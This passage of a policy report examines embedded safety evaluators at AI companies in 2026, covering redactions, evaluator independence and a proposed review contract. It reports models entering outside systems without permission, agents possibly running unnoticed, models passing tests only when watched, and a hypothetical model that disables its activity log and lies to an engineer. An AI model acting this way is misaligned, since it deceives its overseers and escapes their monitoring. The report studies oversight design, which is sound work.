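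But some of what insiders know leaves no data to check, such as the exchange in which Boeing engineers dismissed a colleague's worry about MCAS. An evaluator who heard of such an exchange could publish it only if the company confirmed it, or if emails or test records showed the same thing. If the company refused, Apollo could still report the refusal.

### The argument over publication

By October, the companies' promises of editorial freedom had come into conflict with their fear of losing trade secrets. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies also worried that evaluators working inside one company might carry its secrets to a rival. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators as they worked. Another would have barred an evaluator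 embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Two days later, Anthropic announced terms that seem closer to Amodei's promise. The company cannot veto METR's reports and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic's other evaluators, including Accenture, have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

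Anthropic said it keeps some safety information secret because malicious people could use part of it, and because other details, such as how it trains its models and how much computing power it has, are commercially sensitive. Both concerns are legitimate, but another person who had dealt with the companies told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

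METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Evidence on this question might also help a rival speed up its research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

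For this report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, although three weeks earlier it had announced much narrower categories for redaction. The two organisations may have agreed the terms before the new arrangement began. Anyone judging an agreement should still ask which terms apply to a particular report, because a company's general announcement may not settle that.

METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can see how much was withheld, but they still cannot judge whether METR interpreted the withheld evidence well.

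Apollo calls its equivalent "meta-transparency" rights, and its agreement lets it explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This is a useful standard for disputes over redactions, though it will be harder to apply when a fact is both embarrassing and commercially valuable.

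### Results that only a board committee sees

Transluce's agreement contains a stricter limit. Its staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses internally but has not released, and they cannot publish any results about it, so all of Transluce's public findings will come from tests on released models.

This removes much of the public benefit of placing evaluators inside the company. Apollo argued for embedded evaluation partly because dangerous behaviour can appear in internal use long before a release, and Transluce has to leave out results about that pre-release behaviour. The loss is smaller than it would be for Apollo, because Transluce is mainly judging how good OpenAI's tests are. If a test fails to detect deception in a released model, readers will have reason to doubt it on other models too.

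The full, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's staff cannot hide a bad result from everyone above them, which is what happened at Perkin-Elmer. But the committee is part of the organisation under review, and Transluce's agreement names no government body that would receive the redacted findings. In clinical trials, by contrast, the FDA can ask for the minutes of a trial board's closed meetings.

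The same committee can hear disputes. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and the committee, or go to the committee directly. This process depends on the committee's willingness to overrule the company, which nobody had tested when Transluce published the terms.

Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. It will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluators' minimum operating conditions. If other evaluators also use it, readers can compare arrangements more easily. However, evaluators cannot use AEF-1 to force a company to improve poor conditions.

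### Delays and cooling-off periods

Evaluators may also have to wait before publishing. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure periods, and the company can ask for a delay. Computer security researchers usually wait too, first telling a software maker about a flaw privately so that it can release a fix before criminals learn of it. Weaknesses in an AI model's safeguards should be handled the same way.

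There is less reason to delay publishing a finding about how a company behaves, because it gives an attacker little to exploit. If evaluators find a problem in a model that a company is about to release, a report published two months later can explain the mistake, but it will come too late to prevent it. Evaluators who have to wait for the company's repairs also cannot apply the quick public pressure that AstraZeneca faced over its vaccine figures.

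OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which bar people from moving between certain jobs for a fixed time. To protect reviewers' independence, a cooling-off period has to apply to jobs at the company under review, because a ban on joining its rivals protects trade secrets instead.

Restrictions on working for rivals can also make evaluation worse. Apollo's argument for outside evaluators relies on one organisation applying its skills at several companies. METR, for example, has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A rule limiting individual evaluators to one company at a time would preserve some of the benefit of working across companies if their colleagues could still compare general methods, but it would preserve less of the benefit for comparisons that depend on secret details.

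### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Many AI safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's programme fell far short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow access and only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thought interviews mattered because employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

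OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, the ones most important for checking key safety claims. Depending on the assessment, OpenAI provides model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers responsible, which is much more than a final checkpoint a few days before release.

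But it is not what Altman promised, and the evaluators have said so. Transluce said its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Apollo had said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

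OpenAI has a better case that it met its commitments under the White House Accord. It presented the four agreements as fulfilling those commitments, and Mowshowitz thought this was plausibly true. He also noted that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge, and took the omission as a sign that the company was retreating from it. He still welcomed the programme because OpenAI had picked credible partners and had acted voluntarily.

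Apollo's decision to sign terms it considered inadequate is debatable. Its presence may make the programme look more thorough than it is. But if it had refused, the public would have had no outside account of the training OpenAI did let it examine. Apollo also kept the right to describe the limits, and its complaints about them appeared in the press less than three weeks after the announcement.

### What a company can still refuse

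A voluntary programme lets a company decide which models outsiders see. In September 2026, days before it announced the Accenture partnership, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in the UK that only Washington would review the most advanced models.

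Anthropic declined one test and later gave METR more access than OpenAI gave any of its partners. Declining one test is not evidence that a model is dangerous, but the company made both choices itself. The owner of a nuclear plant, by contrast, cannot turn away the NRC's resident inspector and invite a different reviewer.

Evaluators can do some work without a company's permission. METR was able to assess models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without either company's involvement because both publish models that anyone can download. Developers cannot redact the results of such tests, but the tests cannot show how a developer trained a model or used it internally. The most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI are also not available to download.

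## Checking what the first embedded AI evaluators achieved

Most of the agreements that AI companies signed in autumn 2026 are too recent to judge by their results, but METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims about risk since 2025. On 5 November 2026, it published an assessment based on eleven weeks of privileged access. That assessment is the best test so far of how much an evaluator can learn inside an AI company and how much of that reaches the public.

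### How METR's access grew

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and gave METR drafts to check. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also shared an internal team's critique of the report, sample data from earlier tests and other unpublished evidence. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its verdict would depend on, then asked follow-up questions and interviewed key employees.

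METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of its review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists 3 and 9. METR disclosed both counts and explained that Anthropic had changed its own report to address many of the issues. Without that explanation, the drop could suggest that METR had softened its findings.

Anthropic removed only a few technical details from the public version, such as how it filters training data. It asked METR to comment publicly on whether the cuts were justified, and METR thought they were.

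METR then began to examine whole companies instead of single models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot it ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning, and supplied unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started to run on a small scale without people's knowledge, but could not have made such an operation highly robust against security measures.

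The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier agreements. But each could remove unpublished information about itself, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also leave silently at any point before approving what METR could disclose, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

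In May, METR (2026) was more critical of part of another Anthropic report, which dealt with the risks of letting AI carry out AI research. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR thought the results provided little evidence about risk because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

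Three months after this review, Anthropic gave METR more access than before. This counts against the simplest version of the worry that evaluators lose access if they write a harsh report, though one case does not prove that criticism is safe.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, or roughly 28 person-weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly to analyse data.

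The data included figures on several stages of training, the computing power used in each, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR called this access unprecedented, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

Anthropic could still decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore saw more of how Anthropic develops its models than it had in the spring, but had less direct contact with the newest ones.

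METR wanted to know how fast Anthropic's models were improving compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the team concluded that the models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear instructions and gradable results. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results into one score, originally from the research group Epoch AI. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025.

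| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index scores, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index scores with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on which models METR includes and how difficult it assumes the tasks are, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The real uncertainty is wider than the interval, and at the bottom of the range there is hardly any acceleration. METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to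 such tests less than other developers do.

METR was less sure of the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the explanation, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

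Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that METR had given AI too much credit because companies also use computing power to run experiments. In one model Tadepalli used, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes AI's work and compute is the computing power available for experiments. Doubling both doubles progress, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, which is less than half the gain. Tadepalli put AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50 percent.

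The argument depends on the inference that Anthropic expanded its experiments in step with the help it got from AI, because it had a strong incentive to do so. Outsiders cannot easily check this, since Anthropic treats information about its computing power as commercially sensitive. Even if it is correct, some people would still credit AI with the experiments that became worth running only because of its help.

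On the same day, METR published a companion study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning threshold is set to give a company time to act before the danger becomes serious. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

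### What METR could learn only from inside

The clearest example is a difference between two versions of the same Anthropic report. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The company said it was less confident of this than before. METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speedup just below twofold, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed twofold.

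METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was not false, but nobody outside the company could have known from it how close the company's estimate was to two.

METR also had test scores for models that Anthropic had not released. The newer of these made it look more likely that the rate of progress had increased lastingly. Someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic made a single large jump with its Claude Mythos model and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate. A lasting increase is more worrying because it puts models further ahead of the old trend every month. METR also used the dates on which models became available to most of Anthropic's employees, so it could place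 unreleased models on the same timeline as the others.

By Mowshowitz's account, the internal scores raised the headline estimate only slightly, from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anthropic had already published the 1.7 figure in a document released with an earlier model, so a careful outsider could have come close to the new estimate. For this number, METR's main contribution was to vouch for it as someone other than Anthropic.

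METR learned something closer to tacit design knowledge from the interviews. One researcher said colleagues used to skip some experiments because each could take up to two days to set up, but with AI's help they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it came from AI. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. An experiment that someone can now set up in an afternoon may also still have to wait for a training run.

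METR therefore learned that insiders disagreed, and about what. NASA's managers had no idea that Perkin-Elmer's staff held conflicting data about the Hubble mirror.

The prospect of an outside review also led Anthropic to check its own records more closely. In July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. In August, before METR had examined anything, staff assembling transcripts to share with it found a set that the scan had missed. Anthropic later acknowledged that this set contained a fourth incident, from January.

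### Weighing the redactions

Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers could no longer check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. Anthropic did not remove unwelcome conclusions, however. METR was free to say that the models might have crossed a warning threshold and that Anthropic's public wording could have been more informative.

This matters more when the evidence is ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. Readers can trust a hidden measurement more easily than a hidden judgement, because two competent people taking the same measurement should get similar results. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

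Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, had made a broader version of this point in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argued that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. Financial auditors can publish a short opinion because other people know the rules they applied. The study of whether people might lose control of AI has no settled methods, so readers need to see how an evaluator reached a conclusion.

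In one of its most important findings, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI progress from speeding up further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz thought METR was implying that it had seen a stronger case for acceleration than it could publish. If he is right, the redactions made an alarming conclusion look less well supported than it was.

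Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and admitted that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The second reason is serious for anyone who fears that AI is advancing too quickly, because publishing evidence of rapid progress might speed it up further. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and an outsider cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction served.

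In 2025 METR had examined Anthropic's redactions and called them reasonable. This time it published the company's explanation without endorsing it. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all. He also backed the writer Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could let someone with no commercial interest compare METR's conclusions with the full evidence.

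METR started this work nine weeks before Anthropic announced narrower redaction terms, so the older, broader terms applied. The right to say whether a redaction was justified would have been useful here. But the new terms may not make much more of this kind of evidence public, because Anthropic can still remove information about the design of its models.

### The dispute over METR's independence

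On 16 September 2026, seven weeks before METR published its assessment, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. Gyges's reasons were that METR was too close to Anthropic, that it had too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had.

Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to accountants' independence rules, which treat close personal relationships with the people being audited as a conflict.

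METR acknowledged a related problem in its report on the four companies. It wrote that its work relies on good relationships with them and that this influenced the pilot. It had offered companies the silent exit, set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stood by its conclusions. The disclosure helps readers judge the report, but they still can't see the claims METR left out.

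METR's finances are a better defence. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, and by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. But AI companies give it free use of their models for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so it would still be worse off if it lost a company's goodwill.

METR's published findings also count in its favour. It rejected Anthropic's reasoning in May and questioned the company's public wording in November. A reviewer who had fully adopted Anthropic's outlook would probably have done neither. But METR also agreed with Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 that the overall risk was low, and outsiders cannot rule out that shared assumptions made both organisations too confident.

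Two and a half people can investigate one question in eleven weeks, but they cannot monitor a whole company. The six-person team that Anthropic admitted in October is still small for such a broad remit. Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer, because more money and staff would not give METR a right to stay. METR can check Anthropic's claims by contradicting them in public, but it has no power over the company's conduct.

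### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential material (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). The company said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

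That is the employer's account of a dispute, and it could describe very different conduct. An employee who gives a trade secret to a rival and one who tells an evaluator about a danger without permission may break the same rule. A company has to be able to punish the first, but if it also punishes the second, evaluators will hear less about problems that managers would prefer to keep quiet. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) connected the case with independent testing for this reason.

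The dismissals came about six weeks before OpenAI announced its agreements with embedded assessors. Those agreements make it safer to talk, but only for employees whom OpenAI has approved to speak to Apollo, since they can hardly be accused of misconduct for doing so.

Nobody has measured whether OpenAI's staff became more guarded. Evaluators would have trouble noticing this, since an employee who keeps a worry private looks much like one who has none. In its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether any employees had blown the whistle about the risk report or the work behind it. This was a good question, but a company can answer it only for complaints it knows about.

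## Setting up an arrangement for an AI company, step by step

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has told the companies that build the most advanced AI models to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Congress has passed no law on how these auditors should work, so for now each company and its reviewers must settle the terms by contract. They have eight decisions to make, and the early ones limit the later ones. For example, reviewers who cannot see training records cannot apply a threshold that depends on those records.

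### What the reviewers must find out

The terms of the arrangement should start with the questions that reviewers will answer. Some can be answered from records, such as whether an AI agent used a password that nobody had given it. Others are predictions, such as whether the next model might try to escape human control. The predictions matter most and are much harder to check.

Cotra objected in September 2026 that the science did not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made a model safer or only better at the tests. Most of their safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra wants outside investigators to work like scientists,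 forming hypotheses and looking for many kinds of evidence about them.

This is a strong argument against a certificate declaring a model safe. It has less force against narrow claims, because a single transcript can disprove the claim that a model never tampered with its own monitoring. A sensible contract would therefore list some claims to check and reserve perhaps a third of the reviewers' time for questions of their own. Resident nuclear inspectors already do required checks and are free to follow up anything odd. The drawback is that the company cannot know in advance what reviewers will ask to see, which makes its secrets harder to protect.

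### Who reviews

Unlike METR, government inspectors based at an AI company would have the right to stay. This would require a statute that lets them enter the company, read its records and question its staff. They would also need security clearances, because a foreign government would value what they saw.

The number of inspectors can be small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so two resident inspectors at each would make about ten, compared with about 150 at the NRC. The institute thinks that at that scale, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, but it warns that requiring government assessment is effective only if the responsible agency can keep up with every release. That agency would probably be the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards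 and Innovation (CAISI).

Ten generalists would have the same weakness as the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse, who saw the evidence but could not interpret it. They would need support from specialists, and most people with the right skills work for AI companies. A June 2026 draft bill would have given CAISI $100 million a year and let it pay experts above the normal federal scale, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Money would help with recruitment, but a later government could still cut inspections, as the NRC is doing now.

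A company could set up a monitoring board sooner, because a board needs only a contract. Clinical trial boards have influence partly because everyone agrees in advance what will count as bad news. An AI board would need its measures and thresholds fixed before training begins. This is harder than in a heart trial, where the board can count deaths. Reviewers may disagree about whether a model's answer was deceptive, and a model may gain an ability during training that nobody planned to measure.

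AI developers have to see their own results during training, but the board could keep some evidence to itself by holding private tests. If developers never see these tests, they cannot train a model to pass them, even by accident, which partly addresses Cotra's worry about alignment scores. But the tests would have to run on the company's computers, where staff might read them. The board also can't rely on a test once it has explained a failure to the developers, so it would need people who can keep writing new ones.

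Deputised employees would know the most, including which of the company's own results to distrust. Boeing's record shows that they would need strong protection. Their managers would have to be kept out of decisions about their pay and promotion, and they would need a private line to a regulator. They would also have to be barred from reviewing their own work. Many AI company employees own shares in their employer, which gives them a personal stake in an early release. The regulator would have to choose these employees itself and have enough expertise to check their findings. The FAA struggled to do this even after decades of practice, and the United States has no comparable regulator for AI.

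A company can use its employees' knowledge without making them reviewers. Its contract with the reviewers can let any employee talk to them without telling a manager, and forbid punishment for doing so. For a company that has to act this winter, the most workable arrangement is an outside team that does the daily reviewing, a small board that controls the thresholds, and employees who are free to talk to both. If Congress creates resident government inspectors, they could take over from the outside team.

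### Who appoints and pays them

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress that would let companies pay their own evaluators, provided that the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). This condition would prevent a company from paying for a good result, but the company could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time. Random assignment addressed this problem in the Gujarat audits.

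The NRC's arrangement is better because companies pay fees but the government appoints the inspectors and sets their salaries. Without a statute, several AI companies could pay into a fund at a university or charity, and the fund would choose the reviewers. A company could object to a reviewer only by giving a written reason, which the fund would keep on file. The obstacle is the shortage of reviewers. If only three or four teams are qualified, the fund would have little more choice than the company did.

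Andrew Freedman of the policy group Fathom, quoted in Capitol Releases, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes. A market might draw more people into the work, but verifiers would compete on rigour only if someone other than the companies under review chose them.

Appointments should last at least two years, given how long nuclear inspectors need to learn a plant. Half the team could change at a time, so that those who stay can pass on what they know. After leaving the team, reviewers should wait a year before taking a job at the company, as senior US bank examiners must.

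### What they can see

Resident inspectors at nuclear plants can walk into any part of the plant unannounced. An AI company should give reviewers similar freedom by letting them draw their own random samples from raw records of training and internal use. If the company picks the records, it can leave out unfavorable ones. Reviewers also need to read internal discussions about test results, because engineers may have doubts that they never put in a report.

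This access creates a security risk because anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model. Reviewers rarely need their own copy. They can work on company computers that log what they open and let them run tests but not download the model. The logs need protection too, since a manager could use them to work out what the reviewers suspect and who has been talking to them.

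Trade secrets are harder to handle. A company will sometimes refuse a reviewer's request in order to protect them. The contract should require the company to record each refusal and the reason for it, so that the board can see whether refusals cluster around one subject. Removing half the evidence from the report causes the same problem at a later stage, even if the company refused nothing during the review.

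### What triggers a pause

The terms should specify whether a pause applies to a model's release, the company's own use of it or further training. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that these conditions could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

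That threshold is far too high for reviewers, whatever its merits as a limit on government power. By the time anyone can show that 50 deaths are imminent, a two-week pause may be useless. Clinical trial boards accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, and reviewers should do the same for a temporary pause, because a false alarm delays work by days while a missed fault may spread through the company's systems. The NRC's graded response is also worth copying. A single fault would restrict how the company uses the model, and repeated faults would stop training.

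AI changes quickly enough that some triggers will be out of date before the run ends. The board should be able to add or tighten triggers at any time but loosen them only after the run ends. Otherwise the company could ask for an exception just when a trigger was about to apply. Companies will dislike this rule because idle computers are expensive, and reviewers will feel the pressure that Boeing's unit members felt over delivery dates. Building time for reviews into the schedule would reduce that pressure.

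### Who hears about it, and what the public can read

NASA's Hubble investigators wanted quality inspectors to be able to report to top management without going through the project's managers. The board that objected to AstraZeneca's vaccine figures could also take its concerns to a public institute. An AI reviewer needs both routes, and should report a serious finding to the company's directors and a government office at the same time.

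Anthropic's draft bill would require evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. That deadline is reasonable, but it runs from the end of the assessment, so a long assessment could postpone it for weeks. It should run from when a second reviewer confirms the finding. Companies may also have their own reporting duties, since California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

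Cotra's standard for publication is "evidence transparency", which means sharing as much as possible of the evidence behind a conclusion. Competitors mostly learn about one another's safety methods from public papers, because exchanging details in private is legally and socially difficult. Publication also opens the work to scientists who would suffer from a disaster but do not profit from moving fast. Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff time make complete openness impossible. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, for instance, METR explained its methods but left out its code and the instructions it gave to AI models.

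A contract can protect most trade secrets by limiting redactions to categories listed in advance, as Anthropic's newer terms with METR do. It can also let an outsider with no commercial interest read the unredacted version, but few outsiders could understand it, and those who could would often have ties to another AI company.

### Who audits the reviewers

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would have the GAO report every year on the independence of the organisations that check AI companies, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The GAO is well placed to examine contracts, payments and job moves, but less able to tell whether a reviewer misread a transcript.

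To catch that, a second team could reread a random tenth of the first team's sample, much as college staff remeasured pollution in Gujarat. The company or the board could also plant known faults among the records and count how many the reviewers find. Either check requires giving more people access to secret material. The second team may also belong to the same small circle of friends and former colleagues as the first, so it would help to include university scientists. Publishing evidence also makes a lenient evaluator easier to spot.

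### A hypothetical run of sixteen weeks

A hypothetical company plans a 16-week training run, with reviews at the end of weeks 4, 8, 12 and 16. Six outside reviewers carry out the reviews and report to a board of five. Before training begins, everyone agrees that a "serious fault" means a model getting around a security control or lying to staff about what it did. If one serious fault is confirmed, the company must not give the model to more employees. If two are confirmed in the same review, it must pause training.

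At each review, the team draws 3,000 transcripts at random from the previous four weeks. If 1 transcript in 1,000 shows a serious fault and the transcripts are independent, the team has about a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one with a fault (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰).

As a rule of thumb, reviewers can divide 3 by the rate of the fault they want to detect to find how many transcripts they need for about a 95% chance of catching it. For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 transcripts, they would need 30,000.

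Reading 3,000 transcripts at ten minutes each takes 500 hours, or just over two weeks for six people working full-time. Four reviews would use 50 of the team's 96 person-weeks. An AI model could sort the transcripts first, but it might overlook the same faults as the model under review.

The 95 percent figure also depends on assumptions that may be false. In each row below, the underlying rate is still 1 in 1,000.

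| Circumstances | Chance of seeing at least one fault |
|---|---|
| Transcripts are independent and reviewers recognise every fault | 95% |
| Reviewers recognise only half the faults | 78% |
| The model behaves well whenever it is tested, and only 1,000 of the transcripts come from ordinary use | 63% |
| The sample is ten attempts at each of 300 tasks, and a faulty task goes wrong every time | 26% |
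| The model behaves well whenever it is tested, and all the transcripts come from tests | 0% |

A larger sample does not help with the last row. If a model misbehaves only when it detects no sign of a test, 30,000 test transcripts will look as clean as 3,000. Reviewers should take most of their sample from ordinary work inside the company and compare the model's behavior there with its behavior in tests. This helps less if the model also picks up signs that people read its ordinary work.

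Planted faults can show how much the reviewers miss. If they find 40 of 50, they are recognising about 80 percent, and would need about 3,750 transcripts to get back to a 95 percent chance. With only 50 faults, the true figure could be anywhere from about two-thirds to nine-tenths. Planted faults also test reviewers only on kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has already imagined. Reading more transcripts may not make up for this, just as a bigger sample would not have helped the inspectors at Davis-Besse.

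### From a finding to a public notice

In the same hypothetical run, the first review finds no problems. During the second, at week 8, a reviewer finds two transcripts in which the model switched off an activity log and then told an engineer that the log had been on. A colleague who has not seen the first reviewer's notes reads both transcripts and agrees. Training stops that evening because the company had accepted the rule before it knew what it would lose by following it.

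The team tells the company's directors and CAISI within 72 hours. It also gives a rough estimate of the scale. At a rate of two faults in 3,000, the company's 240,000 transcripts from those four weeks would contain about 160. But because the estimate is based on only two faults, the true number could be anywhere from about 20 to nearly 600.

The company then searches every transcript for the same pattern, with the reviewers watching, and finds 140 cases. Almost all date from after week 6, when developers added tasks that rewarded speed. Logging had been slowing the model down. An engineer tells the reviewers that a colleague noticed missing logs in week 7 and blamed a software bug. Without that conversation, the reviewers might not have learned that the company's monitoring had picked up the problem and someone had dismissed it.

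The board recommends going back to the checkpoint from week 6, removing the new tasks and holding an extra review two weeks after training resumes. The board only advises, so the company can refuse. If it does, its chief executive has to sign a written explanation, which goes to CAISI and into the public notice. In this case the company agrees and repeats two weeks of training, in addition to a ten-day pause.

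Two weeks after the finding, the reviewers publish a one-page notice. It describes the fault in general terms and gives the number of cases, whether anyone outside the company was affected, what the company decided and whether the reviewers agreed. The notice does not explain how the model switched off the log, because the company is still fixing that weakness, but it gives a date for the full report.

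Everything after week 8 depends on the reviewers recognising the fault. If they had missed it, they might have caught it in the third review, but by then the model would have had another month of practice, and more employees would have been relying on it. If the model had learned to hide the missing log entries as well, the reviewers could have found nothing wrong in all four reviews.

### What three bills in Congress would add

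A company could abandon every step of this arrangement when its contract ended. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. They asked for independent audits that companies cannot refuse.

Hashim and colleagues compared the three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had proposed by 4 December. None of the bills is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

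| | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act |
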